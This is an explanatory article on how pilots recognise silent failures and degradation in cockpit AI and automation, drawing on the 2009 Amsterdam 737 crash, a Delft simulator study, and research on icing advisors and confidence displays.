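# How pilots recognise the limits and degradation of AI systems in flight operations

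## How an AI system can fail without telling the pilot

An AI system is software whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data. Developers collect many examples, such as photographs of runways with the corners marked, and an algorithm adjusts a model's numbers until its answers come close to the marks. Conventional automation, such as an autopilot that holds a selected altitude, follows rules that engineers wrote. Companies and researchers are now building AI systems to find runways, spot hazards in the air, compare diversion airports and search flight documentation.

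Any of these systems can give wrong output with no alert or other announcement, which is called a silent failure. The display stays lit and keeps updating, so the system appears to work. A system can also degrade, meaning that its output gets worse while it keeps running, for example because rain has covered the camera. In both cases the crew may be the last people able to catch the error, and they have to do so from what they can see, hear or already know, sometimes in the last seconds of an approach.

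### Cockpit AI in late 2026

Most of this technology is not yet in use on the flight deck. In *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, Siff (2026) counted more than a dozen companies working on AI-related cockpit products, some of which are already on the market for general aviation (roughly, flying outside the airlines and the military). Siff's examples include Merlin Pilot, a virtual safety pilot whose maker eventually aims for autonomous flight, and Daedalean's PilotEye, which uses cameras to detect collision hazards. SyberJet, a maker of light business jets, is developing an assistant called SyberPilot. In *SyberJet Unveils AI-Assisted Cockpit System*, Ryan (2026) reports that the company plans to start flight tests of the avionics in 2027 and to certify the aircraft in 2032.

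Large manufacturers are at an earlier stage. Airbus signed an agreement with the French AI company Mistral in May 2026, with documentation and pilot assistance as the first intended uses, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*. MIT researchers have a system called Air-Guardian that monitors the pilot, tracking the pilot's eyes and assisting when attention wavers, as MIT News' *Virtual Co-Pilots And Beyond* notes. In a September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), said that developers were exploring assistance to aircrew and that it expected near-term uses of AI in aviation to be incremental. Operators of business aircraft already use AI in their work, but AIN's *AI in Business Aviation* (2026) includes advice not to trust it with anything that demands certainty.

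The time a pilot has to catch an error depends partly on who acts on the system's output, and EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning classifies systems on that basis. At Level 1, the system informs or advises and the pilot decides and acts, so a wrong answer has no effect until the pilot follows it. At Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions while the pilot oversees it and can override it, so a wrong answer may move the aircraft before anyone has agreed to it. A new version, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, adds Level 3, where the human may be remote or absent.

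The European rules are unfinished. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025 and took comments until March. As of September, it had not responded to them, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

### Why a trained model keeps answering

When conventional equipment fails, pilots can often see or hear that it has. If a receiver for the instrument landing system (radio beams that guide an aircraft down to the runway) loses its signal, a warning flag replaces the needle. An autopilot sounds a tone when it disconnects, and a failed screen goes blank. Pilots learn of such faults because an engineer foresaw them and wrote a test for each, such as showing the flag if the signal falls below a set strength. The tests do not cover everything, and conventional automation can also act on bad data with no clear warning, as it did in an accident at Amsterdam in 2009.

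By default, a trained model gives an output even when it cannot give a correct one. EASA defines such a model as a function that maps inputs to outputs, with parameters that come from training, and a function of this sort usually has a value for every input in the right format. For example, a model that takes black-and-white images of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels receives each one as a list of a million numbers, and it returns an answer whether the image shows a runway, a ploughed field or the inside of a lens cap. A routine equipment test finds no fault because no part has broken.

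A high confidence score does not prove that the training data contained anything similar to the image. A model that sorts images into "runway" and "no runway" typically computes a raw score for each, *a* and *b*, and turns them into percentages. The share for "runway" is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ), and the two shares always add up to 100%. The formula has no term for how unfamiliar the picture is, so raw scores of 4 and 0 give "runway" 98% whether the picture shows a runway or a canal that happens to produce the same scores.

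The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the training industry, that a system at the edge of its design limits may stop answering or may offer a made-up solution without alerting the user. It is much easier to deal with a system that stops answering, because the pilot can at least notice that the answer is missing.

Developers can add a runtime monitor, software that checks the model's inputs or outputs in flight and flags suspect ones, but the monitor also makes errors. Established standards for aviation software do not solve the problem either. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes their shortcomings to the shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development. Engineers can trace a line of conventional code to a written requirement, but they cannot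 do this for the millions of numbers in a neural network.

### Four conditions that produce wrong answers

An AI component may receive input from outside its operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions and inputs in which its developers intend it to work. For example, a crew might use a runway finder whose ODD covers only daylight and bare pavement to approach a runway under fresh snow. An ODD can restrict weather, geography and time of day, and EASA allows one limit to depend on another, so a developer might accept 3 kilometres of visibility when the sun is high but require 8 when it is low.

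This makes the ODD hard for a pilot to apply. An ODD can also be narrower than the operating range of the larger system that contains the component, with stricter weather limits for instance, so a flight can be normal for the system but out of range for the model inside it. The list of limits may also be incomplete. EASA uses "novelty" for data that falls inside every stated limit but would have fallen outside the ODD if the developers had included one more parameter. A crew that checked each listed limit would find nothing wrong. An input can also satisfy the ODD and still be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. For example, the ODD may permit steeply sloping runways although the training photographs contained none.

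Degraded input can cause trouble well inside the ODD. For example, the weather may be within limits and the airport familiar, but vibration blurs the camera image on final approach, and the estimated position of the runway threshold starts to wander by tens of metres. EASA mentions blur, brightness and contrast as possible ODD parameters, so the developer decides how degraded an input can be before it falls outside the ODD. The pilot cannot see that boundary, and the output worsens gradually, with no event to mark when it becomes unusable.

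A model can also make errors on good input. For example, it may mark a parallel taxiway as the runway on a clear day with a clean lens. Developers measure accuracy as an average over a set of test images, so a model with high accuracy can still get individual images wrong. A model that is right on 99.9% of images and processes ten a second gives a wrong answer every 100 seconds on average. Successive images on an approach are nearly identical, so an error in one tends to recur in the next. The model can therefore give a wrong answer that is steady and plausible, whereas scattered errors would show up as a flicker that simple software could filter out.

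The last condition is a change in the world since the model was trained. For example, if an airport replaces its incandescent approach lights with LEDs, which give off far less heat, a model that learned to find the lights in infrared images has only a faint pattern to detect. EASA calls this "model drift", even though the model itself has not changed since it was approved.

In offline learning, developers freeze the model at the end of development, whereas in online learning the model's parameters keep changing in operation as new data arrive. EASA's current proposal bars online learning in service. The agency told Halldale that learning should take place offline and that updates should arrive through controlled, documented changes. Some writing on pilot training assumes instead that a cockpit system rewrites itself from flight to flight. Under the European proposal, a pilot should expect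 a frozen image model to treat the same picture the same way until somebody installs a new version.

Ryan reports that SyberJet's planned avionics will accept software updates over the air. An update that included the model could make a familiar aid behave differently on the next flight. Drift itself is hard to detect from one cockpit because each crew sees only one odd approach. EASA therefore looks to in-service monitoring, where recorded data from many flights can reveal a trend.

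### What a pilot can notice

A degradation cue is anything a pilot can perceive that indicates unreliable output. The most direct cues come from the system itself, such as an alert, a flag, a falling confidence figure or a withdrawn answer. The pilot has to notice the cue, understand it, believe it and know what to do next. Belief is easily lost, because a monitor that often raises false alarms gives crews a reason to discount it. Pilots also have to learn that the absence of an alert is only weak evidence that the system is working, because a monitor will miss some real failures.

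A pilot can see signs of a problem in the system's output before any alert appears. The runway outline may jump sideways, the recommended diversion airport may change and then change back within a minute, or a steering command may correct late and by a large amount. To notice these signs, the pilot has to keep watching, remember the previous output and have some idea of how the output changes when the system works normally. A pilot who glances over every thirty seconds will read the current value and miss the reversal. Blur and other degraded input often cause this instability, but in the taxiway error the outline stays as steady as a correct one.

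Pilots can detect a steady error by comparing the system's output with an independent source, such as the view through the windscreen, radio guidance, a satellite position, the chart or a controller. They usually have to make this comparison without a prompt and, if the two disagree, work out which is wrong. The source must also be truly independent. Two displays that use the same camera will agree with each other even if both are wrong, and a second pilot who has been looking at the same display is not a much better check.

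Pilots who know that a camera-based system does badly in low sun or on snow can prepare before anything goes wrong, by checking it more often in those conditions or deciding during the briefing to leave it off. Aviation Week's *Pilot Urges Fellow Aviators To Recognize Automation's Limits* reports that the pilot Alex Fiorini told a safety meeting in October 2026 that pilots must know when cockpit automation stops helping. Pilots can apply this knowledge in flight only after developers have found the weak spots and airlines have taught pilots about them. Snow only makes failure more likely, so the system can still give a correct answer in snow or a wrong one in sunshine.

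These cues differ as much in when they appear as in what they show. A crew may know about low sun an hour before landing, but a jump in the runway outline may first appear when the aircraft is 60 metres above the ground. An airliner at 140 knots on the usual three-degree path descends at a little under 4 metres a second, so the crew would have about 16 seconds before touchdown to notice the jump, decide what to do and climb away.

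### Complacency, automation bias and calibrated trust

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. A complacent pilot misses odd behaviour by the system and disagreement between it and another source, because noticing either depends on looking.

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. A crew makes a commission error when it follows wrong advice, for example by turning towards an airport that a diversion adviser has ranked first even though the runway is too short. A crew makes an omission error when it fails to act because the system didn't prompt it, for example when the adviser gives no warning of a shrinking fuel margin. Automation bias can persist even when pilots check the evidence, so a pilot may see that the chart contradicts the adviser's recommendation and still follow it.

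Design and training aim for calibrated trust, meaning that pilots rely on a system as much as its reliability in the current conditions warrants. EASA warns against under-trust as well as over-trust. A pilot who ignores a correct warning because the last three were false trusts the system too little. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA treats reliance as excessive when the user is unable to exercise oversight. This criterion is useful to designers, who can test whether pilots are able to oversee the system. It is less useful in line operations, where a pilot may be able to check the system but not do so.

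When failures are rare, experience alone is a poor guide to how much a pilot should trust a system. Suppose a pilot has flown 300 approaches with a runway-detection system and has never seen it fail. If each approach carries the same independent chance of failure *p*, the chance of no failures in 300 approaches is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. By the usual statistical standard, the record therefore rules out only failure rates above about one in 100. The pilot cannot tell from it whether the system fails once in 500 approaches or once in a million. If only five of the approaches took place in snow, the record for snow rules out only failure rates above about 45%, though the pilot's confidence probably rests on all 300. These figures also assume that the pilot would have noticed a failure.

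## Faults that automation hides: the 2009 Amsterdam crash and a simulator test of pilots

The aircraft that crashed at Amsterdam in 2009 had only conventional automation, as did the simulator in which researchers at Delft University of Technology later tested 20 pilots. Both cases matter for AI systems because there is an almost second-by-second record of what pilots can perceive when a system acts on bad input or hides a growing problem.

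### How a false height cut the engine power

On 25 February 2009 Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul, stalled on its approach to Schiphol airport and hit a field 1.5 kilometres short of the runway. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. A first officer in training was flying from the right seat. The captain, in the left seat, was instructing as well as monitoring, and a safety pilot sat behind them. The main account of the crash is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

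This aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by timing a radio echo. The left one supplied the captain's display and the autothrottle, which sets engine power. The right one supplied the first officer's display and the right-hand autopilot, which was in use. The autothrottle would switch to the right altimeter only if the left one marked its data as unusable, which would also make a red flag appear on the captain's display. On this flight the left altimeter gave a height of −8 feet and marked it as valid, so no flag appeared and the autothrottle kept using it. Investigators never found the cause of the false reading.

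The autothrottle has a landing mode that pulls the thrust levers to idle just before touchdown. It engages when the radio height is below 27 feet, the flaps are out beyond 12.5 degrees, the autothrottle is controlling speed, and the aircraft is neither holding a selected altitude nor moving to one. At 2,000 feet, every condition except the last was met. Shortly after 10:24:09, the crew selected a descent at a fixed vertical speed, which met the last condition, and the levers moved to idle. The Board's tests showed that this type of autothrottle responded to such a radio height as its designers had intended.

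Air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards the runway late, so it was about 170 feet above the glide path, the sloping line it should follow down. It had to lose both height and speed, and idle power is normal for that. Once the aircraft was on the path, the autopilot kept it there by raising the nose as the speed fell.

### The cues on the approach

The explanations in the last column are inferences, mostly the Board's, from the flight recorders and from research on other crews.

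| Time | Cue and where it appeared | What else it could have meant | Why the crew did not act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:15 to 10:23, on and off | Landing gear warning horn, first above 8,000 feet | A nuisance warning | The captain said "radio altimeter", but no pilot manual linked that fault to engine power |
| Same period, at times | −8 feet on the captain's display | A fault confined to the left-hand instruments | The first officer's display was correct and the right-hand autopilot was flying |
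| 10:22:58 | Autopilot disconnect horn when the crew tried to add the second autopilot | A selection made in the wrong order, which it also was | One autopilot was enough in that visibility, so they re-engaged it and continued |
| From about 10:24:15 | The word "RETARD" at the top of both main displays | Little else, since it named the landing mode | Nobody called it out, and research shows that pilots do not actively look at mode messages |
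| From about 10:24:15 | Thrust levers at idle | A normal descent to the glide path | For over a minute, idle power was what the crew expected |
| About 10:25:20 | Amber warning light for the speed brakes, together with the green one | A speed-brake fault | They moved the lever several times and accepted the green light |
| From 10:25:23 | Speed below the selected 144 knots, on both displays | A brief dip while settling at a new speed | Both pilots were working through the landing checklist |
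| From about 10:25:32 | Nose rising from 5 to 10 degrees, on both displays | The autopilot correcting the flight path | The checklist was still in progress |
| 10:25:38 | Flashing amber box around the speed, on both displays | Nothing harmless | The captain was about to have the safety pilot alert the cabin crew |

At 10:24:36, when the thrust levers were already at idle, the safety pilot announced a radio altimeter failure and the captain acknowledged it. But the pilots did not know that the autothrottle used the left altimeter even when the right-hand autopilot was flying. Boeing had warned against using the autothrottle for landing with a failed radio altimeter, but only in a guide for faults known before departure.

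For about 75 seconds after the aircraft left 2,000 feet, falling speed and idle power were both normal. The crew then had to notice that the power had not increased, which is much harder than noticing something that has happened. The speed display did not help much, because it shows speed as figures on a moving tape, which a pilot has to read, whereas the needle on an old round dial showed the speed at a glance. When the captain read 500 feet aloud from the right side of the display, the left side showed about 125 knots, 19 below the selected speed.

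The airline's rules required a crew in cloud to abandon the landing if the approach was not stable at 1,000 feet, a safeguard that did not depend on understanding the fault. At that height the flaps were not fully out, the power was too low, the speed was too high and the checklist was incomplete. The Board concluded that the captain should have gone around, though it cited research showing that many crews continue such approaches because a landing still looks possible.

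The stall warning, a shaking of the control columns, began at 10:25:47, about 460 feet above the ground. Within a second someone, probably the first officer, began pushing the thrust levers forward. The captain then took control, the levers stopped about halfway, and the autothrottle pulled them back to idle. One of the pilots disconnected the autothrottle at 10:25:50, but full power did not come until nine seconds after the warning began. By then the aircraft had stalled with 400 to 450 feet of height left, and recovery from a stall takes 500 to 800 feet. Simulator tests showed that a normal recovery would have worked if the pilots had started it within about five seconds of the warning. The captain had not practised this recovery for years, because European rules required the exercise only when a pilot first qualified on the aircraft type.

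### Why other crews caught the same fault

The landing mode had engaged too early on two other flights by the same aircraft in the two days before the crash, and the Board learned of four more cases on other 737s later in 2009. All six flights landed safely. In the four later cases the pilots took over the levers within 10 seconds, and the speed fell no more than 4 knots below the selected value.

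The crew at Damascus took much longer to respond the day before the crash. When the mode engaged, their aircraft was at 209 knots with 155 selected, so idle power again looked right for more than a minute. The mode stayed active for 94 seconds, and the speed fell 16 knots too low. In most of the quick cases, the power dropped late in the approach, when idle was plainly wrong, and in three of the six both autopilots also disconnected. A first officer at Calgary was flying manually with a hand on the thrust levers and felt them move. The four later crews may also have been more alert, since Boeing had written to every 737 operator about the accident in March.

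Boeing had reviewed two similar events in 2004 and decided they were not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warnings to intervene. Most of the outcomes above fit that view, but it fails when a fault begins at a moment that makes its effects look normal, as at Amsterdam and Damascus. After the crash, Boeing advised crews to monitor their instruments carefully. Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, written for the Board, objected that this amounted to telling pilots to "stare harder" at the machine while a single failure could still lead to an accident. The crash supports the objection, since all three qualified pilots in the cockpit were busy during the same 24 seconds.

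Crews also have little reason to report a fault that causes no harm. The accident aircraft's two altimeters had disagreed on 148 of its previous 1,143 flights, and pilots had reported only a few of these cases. When automation does something its crew did not expect, the event is usually called an automation surprise. Dutch pilots surveyed for *Automation surprise* (2017) experienced about three such events a year on average, and fewer than 10% of the cases reviewed led to an undesired aircraft state.

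### The Delft experiment

Accident reports cannot show how often pilots would catch a hidden problem, because investigators mostly see the cases that went wrong. *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) provides some figures from an experiment. Twenty professional pilots flew a moving simulator set up as a Piper Seneca, a light aircraft with two propeller engines. The researchers told them the purpose was to judge the simulator's realism and asked them to call out anything odd as if to a co-pilot.

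Each pilot faced two gradual problems, once flying by hand and once with the autopilot on. In one, the left engine lost all its power over 60 seconds. In the other, ice made the elevator (the tail surface that controls the nose) less effective, so the nose tended to rise. Four other flights, two of them with no fault, made the test flights harder to recognise. The simulator had a back-driven control column, which moved with the autopilot's inputs. As ice built up with the autopilot on, the column moved slowly forward and reached its stop after 92 seconds. If the pilot did nothing, the aircraft then stalled.

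Every pilot eventually noticed every problem, so the useful comparison is how long they took.

| Problem | Flown by | Mean time to detection | Range | Most common first cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | Autopilot | 20.4 s | 9–39 s | Engine pressure gauge (13 of 20) |
| Engine failure | Hand | 20.8 s | 8–42 s | Rolling and yawing (13 of 20) |
| Ice | Autopilot | 77.7 s | 52–95 s | Column movement (12 of 20) |
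| Ice | Hand | 69.8 s | 37–92 s | Nose tending to rise (20 of 20) |

The autopilot made no difference to detection of the engine failure, probably because a gauge showed the loss of power directly and pilots who were not steering had time to look at it. No instrument showed the ice. The eight-second difference in the average time taken to notice it narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.058), but this understates how late some pilots noticed it. With the autopilot on, eight of the 20 pilots noticed the ice only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two when flying by hand.

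Touch seems to explain much of this. Two of the 13 pilots who kept their hands on the column while the autopilot flew through the ice noticed the problem only at the stall, compared with six of the seven who did not. Pilots with their hands on the column noticed 23 seconds earlier on average. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so some of the difference may be because more careful pilots are more likely to hold the column. In the engine failure, 13 pilots also had their hands on the moving column, but none named it as the first cue. A moving control therefore seems to help most when no better cue is available. Van den Eijkel and colleagues note that newer aircraft increasingly use controls that stay still while the autopilot flies.

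The pilots found it easier to notice a problem than to identify it. Only six suggested ice, while others suspected a jammed elevator or shifted cargo. An icing advisor could help pilots recognise ice. The times measured in the simulator do not transfer directly to airline flying, because the pilots were using an unfamiliar cockpit and were probably more alert than on an ordinary flight, and because jet airliners would give warnings for problems like these.

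### How compensation removes the cue

Automation hid the ice in the Delft simulator and the loss of engine power at Amsterdam in the same way. Suppose a disturbance of size *d* pushes the aircraft off its path and a controller applies a correction *u*. The crew sees the difference, *d* − *u*, which stays near zero as long as the controller can match the disturbance. Once the correction reaches its maximum, any further growth in *d* appears immediately and in full. Until then, the evidence of the disturbance is in *u*, which was the position of the column in the Delft simulator and the angle of the nose at Amsterdam.

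At Amsterdam, a pilot who checked only the glide path would have seen a good approach almost to the end. Holding a steady path takes nearly constant lift, which depends on the square of the speed and on the wing's angle to the airflow, so the angle has to increase as the aircraft slows. With a stall speed of about 105 knots, an aircraft flying at speed *V* needs roughly (105/*V*)² of the maximum lift available at that speed. This is 53% at 144 knots, 71% at 125 and 96% at 107, roughly the speed at which the control columns began to shake.

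A human pilot can hide a problem in the same way. The two who noticed the ice late while flying by hand had apparently been correcting for it without realising. Some others let go of the column to see what the aircraft would do, which removes *u* and exposes *d*.

### What carries over to trained models

The false height closely resembles a silent failure in a trained model. One component produced a wrong value in the right format, marked it as good, and passed it to a second component that could not check it. A camera-based system that estimated height could start the same chain. The Amsterdam crash also shows that knowing a component has failed is of limited use if pilots do not know what else depends on it.

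Compensation can also hide a model's errors. If engineers smooth a runway finder's output by averaging successive images, the crew no longer sees the flicker that might have been the first sign of a dirty lens, and notices a problem only when the errors are too large for the smoothing to hide. An autopilot that steers by the model's estimate can hide even more. If the estimate drifts slowly sideways, the autopilot follows it, and the deviation needle stays centred because it uses the same estimate. At Amsterdam both displays showed the correct airspeed throughout, but a crew following a drifting runway estimate would need an independent source to notice the error.

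One remedy is to compare two sources. From 2006, new 737s had software that allowed the landing mode only if the two altimeters agreed to within 20 feet. The software could not run on about 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, and the Dutch Safety Board found that it could not always prevent the mode from engaging by mistake. Comparing two trained models is a weaker check if they learned from similar data, because they are then not independent sources.

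A system that only gives advice lacks these physical limits. If a diversion adviser ranks the wrong airport first, no control column reaches a stop and no stall warning sounds, so the error can persist without producing anything the crew can feel. Pilots also learn in training what a failing engine does to an aircraft, but they have no comparable knowledge of how a particular neural network fails. Investigators could trace the loss of power at Amsterdam to a short list of written conditions, which instructors can teach. In December 2009 the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended training scenarios with false radio heights. A neural network has no such list of conditions, so instructors would have to build their scenarios from failures that developers had found in testing or airlines had met in service.

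## Showing pilots how confident an icing advisor is

In the late 1990s, researchers at the University of Illinois and Ohio State University began designing an icing advisor that could supply the diagnosis most pilots in the Delft simulator missed. In *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe software that detects ice by comparing how the aircraft is flying with how it would fly without ice. A neural network then uses the differences to estimate how severe the icing is.

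Pilots have few other ways to get this information. Of the 386 regional airline pilots who answered the project's survey, 93% relied mainly on visual checks to detect and diagnose ice. These checks fail at night or when the ice is out of view, such as on the tail, and pilots make them only after suspecting ice. But an advisor can also be wrong. Nadine Sarter, who worked on the pilot's side of the project, ran two simulator experiments with colleagues to see what happens when it is.

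### Why wing ice and tail ice need opposite responses

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle. Ice lowers the angle at which this happens, so an iced wing can stall at a speed that would normally be safe. The pilot recovers by pushing the control column forward, which lowers the nose and reduces the angle.

The horizontal tail works like an upside-down wing, pushing the back of the aircraft down so that the nose doesn't drop. When the pilot extends the flaps for landing, the wing's lift increases and moves backwards, so the tail has to push down harder, according to Aviation Week's *Instruction Needed For Tail Plane Icing, Part 1*. On susceptible aircraft, the air flowing down off the flaps also meets the tail at a steeper angle. An iced tail may then stall and lose its downward push, and the nose drops. The pilot has to pull back hard, according to Flying's *Ice-Contaminated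 Tailplane Can Bring About Deadly Consequences*.

Wrong advice is therefore worse than no advice, because pulling back deepens a wing stall and pushing forward steepens the dive in a tail stall. The aircraft's motion gives the pilot some guidance. Deters, Dimock and Selig, who developed the project's flight simulator, associate a sudden drop of the nose with tail ice and a sudden roll with wing ice. But the nose can also drop in a wing stall.

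*Flying* adds that very few aircraft are prone to tail stalls, although a widely watched video led many pilots to treat tail-stall recovery as the standard recovery for icing. Advice to pull back would therefore almost always be wrong on most aircraft.

### Status displays and command displays

An advisor can report where the ice is and leave the response to the pilot (a status display), or it can recommend the response (a command display). Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared the two in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*. Of the 27 commercial pilots in the study, nine had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had no aid.

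Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking of the airframe or the controls. Eight approaches had wing ice, eight had tail ice and four had none. The aid was right 70% of the time. The experimenters chose when the aid would be wrong, so the errors did not come from a trained model. They also varied how familiar the icing was, when it began and whether the autopilot was on.

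Both displays helped pilots when the information was accurate but left them worse off than having no aid when it was inaccurate. Bragg and colleagues report stall rates for the two displays combined of 30% with no aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information.

On these figures, the aid seems to have done more harm than good overall. If it was right on 70% of the approaches with ice, the expected stall rate is 0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89%, or about 39%, compared with 30% for pilots who had no aid. It would have had to be right about 83% of the time to match the unaided rate. The true threshold may be higher, because pilots would probably check a more reliable aid less often and so catch fewer of its errors.

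Wrong advice did the most damage when it came as a command or when the icing was unfamiliar. Pilots with a status display still had to choose a response, which gave them a moment to compare the reported location with the shaking they could feel, while pilots with a command display could act without making that comparison. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, the psychologist Chris Wickens puts the general point as "The higher the tree, the harder it falls." The more a system does for its user, the more it helps when it works and the worse the user copes when it fails.

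Sarter and Schroeder suggest that status displays may be preferable unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues see a case for commands when a pilot must act immediately, as in a stall, and for status displays when there is more time or when a wrong action would be very serious. In an icing stall close to the ground, the pilot must act immediately and a wrong action would be very serious, so their advice supports both kinds of display. If the aid is wrong three times in ten, the status display looks like the better choice even then.

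### A confidence level that changes in flight

A pilot who knows only that an aid is right 70% of the time cannot tell whether its current advice is wrong. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether a continually updated confidence level would help. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. The experimenters told one group of 15 only the aid's overall reliability and showed the other 15 its current confidence. Taylor, in a briefing on trust calibration, calls the second group's display a "confidence trend display" because it also showed how the confidence had changed over time.

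The pilots who saw the aid's confidence level change had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated its accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. In icing, the two responses are opposites, pulling back and pushing forward. A pilot who has pulled back and feels the shaking get worse may still recover by pushing forward, but first has to consider that the advice was wrong, and low confidence on the display is a reason to do that early.

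A change in confidence can therefore alert pilots that the aid is degrading. Suppose an aid shows high confidence on 50 of 100 approaches and is right on 45 of them, then shows low confidence on the other 50 and is right on 25. Of its 30 errors, 25 come with low confidence, so the display gives some warning of most errors. The warning can arrive before the pilot acts on the advice. The trend line also helps a pilot who looks away, because a fall in confidence stays visible after it happens.

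McGuirl and Sarter describe their aid as based on a neural network, but their study tested how pilots used confidence information, not whether a real network could supply a confidence level worth showing. The network that Bragg and colleagues describe illustrates the difficulty of supplying one. In 230 simulated flights, its error exceeded 1% of the difference between a clean and a typically iced aircraft only 0.31% of the time. But its training data came from the same 230 flights, all of them steady and level, so an approach with changing power and moving flaps would have been out-of-distribution.

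The network also depended heavily on simulated measurements of the forces on the control surfaces, which real sensors might not match. The researchers found that long waves of rising and sinking air, 8 to 24 kilometres from crest to crest, could reduce an aircraft's performance in much the same way as ice. A confidence level that fell in such air would be useful, but the network gave only an estimate of icing severity.

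### Why calibration is not enough

Output confidence is calibrated if advice given 70% confidence is right about 70% of the time. An aid that shows 70% on every approach can be perfectly calibrated, yet it gives the pilot no more information than McGuirl and Sarter's comparison group had. Pilots can use confidence to recognise degradation only if it is also lower when the advice is wrong. The usual confidence score from an image classifier can stay high on unfamiliar input, though engineers have other ways to compute uncertainty.

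Uncertainty and danger do not always coincide. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025), researchers labelled drone flights for unsafe states and for signs of uncertainty. These signs appeared at least a few seconds before 64% to 89% of the unsafe states. The other 11% to 36% had no significant sign, so a warning based on uncertainty would have missed them. Some safe flights also showed uncertainty, which could have set off false alarms.

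*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a 2026 review, found that a mismatch between a system's confidence and its accuracy tends to produce over-reliance or a loss of trust, whereas well-calibrated confidence helps people decide when to rely on the system. The studies of confidence it covers all used simulated AI systems, where the experimenter can make sure that "90% confident" means right nine times in ten. The developer of a real model has to achieve this calibration in conditions that may differ from the test data.

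Even perfectly calibrated confidence may not help. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, asked 131 students to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for a series of missions. An aid recommended one of them, and about half the students also saw whether it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned that these labels meant 90% and 60%, and the advice matched the labels exactly. In each block of 100 missions, it was right and wrong this often:

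| Confidence shown | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 45 | 5 |
| Somewhat confident | 30 | 20 |

The labels made no difference to overall accuracy. Students who saw them accepted 89% of the right advice and rejected 72% of the wrong advice, compared with 88% and 73% for students who did not. The students who saw the labels did pay attention to them, rejecting 74% of the wrong advice when the aid was somewhat confident but only 64% when it was highly confident. High-confidence errors are the most worrying for aviation because a confidence display does not reveal them.

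The table also shows the danger of always disagreeing with low-confidence advice, as many of McGuirl and Sarter's pilots said they did, according to Tatasciore and colleagues. In the vehicle task, a person who accepted all the advice would have been right 75 times in 100. A person who accepted only the high-confidence advice and reversed the rest would have been right 65 times, 45 by accepting and 20 by reversing. When there are only two options, reversing low-confidence advice improves accuracy only if that advice is wrong more than half the time. Otherwise the pilot should treat low confidence as a reason to check another source, which takes time.

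This may be why the instructor pilots benefited and the students did not. The pilots could feel the aircraft respond and could change their minds, whereas the students had at most 25 seconds to make a single choice. The pilots also had far more relevant experience.

### What the transparency reviews found

Showing confidence is one form of automation transparency, which means letting users see what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Other forms include showing the raw data or the reasons behind a recommendation. Reviews of research on transparency reach different conclusions.

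Of the 15 studies Wickens counts, 12 found that transparency reduced the harm when automation failed, and none found that it increased the harm. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a systematic review of 17 experiments, found that the effects of transparency were generally positive but uneven. The benefits came without extra mental workload when people were responding to a system's proposals or supervising it. Only two of the 17 experiments concerned civil aviation.

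The ten studies in Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* did not support the conclusion that transparency improves task performance on average. But according to *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), another meta-analysis, by Sargent and colleagues, found that transparency greatly improved accuracy and also made people depend more on the automation.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from using one name for very different displays. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of whether people recognise failures, because it can rise when they accept more of the right advice. This happened when Tatasciore and colleagues gave the students a fuller account of the aid's reasoning. Acceptance of right advice rose from about 86% to 91%, but rejection of wrong advice rose only from 72% to 73%. The display showed which factors the aid had counted, so a careful student could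 have seen that it had left out the rain, for example. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) found that such information helped people who scored higher on a measure of attention but not those who scored lower.

### The cost in attention

A confidence display works only if the pilot looks at it, and on an approach the pilot must also watch the airspeed, the flight path and the view outside. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes that continually monitoring such information can increase workload. Tatasciore's students did not report more work overall when they had confidence labels, but they took longer to decide when the aid was only somewhat confident. Taking longer over a doubtful case is sensible in a laboratory, but a pilot in a stall may not have the time.

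The format matters too. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, asked 104 people to answer customer emails with the help of an AI system that ranked the possible replies. Some saw its confidence as decimal numbers and others as traffic lights. In two cases the system ranked the right reply second:

- In one, the wrong reply had a yellow light and the right reply a red one. Only 43 of the 51 people with traffic lights answered correctly, compared with 51 of the 53 with numbers (0.50 and 0.24).
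- In the other, both replies had yellow lights, and 45 of the 51 people with traffic lights answered correctly. Of those with numbers (0.57 and 0.43), only 35 of 53 did.

The red light seems to have discouraged people from choosing the right answer, while two yellow lights made them think for themselves. The emails also differed in difficulty, so the experiment cannot show which format is better. It does show that the same level of confidence can help or mislead people depending on how designers present it.

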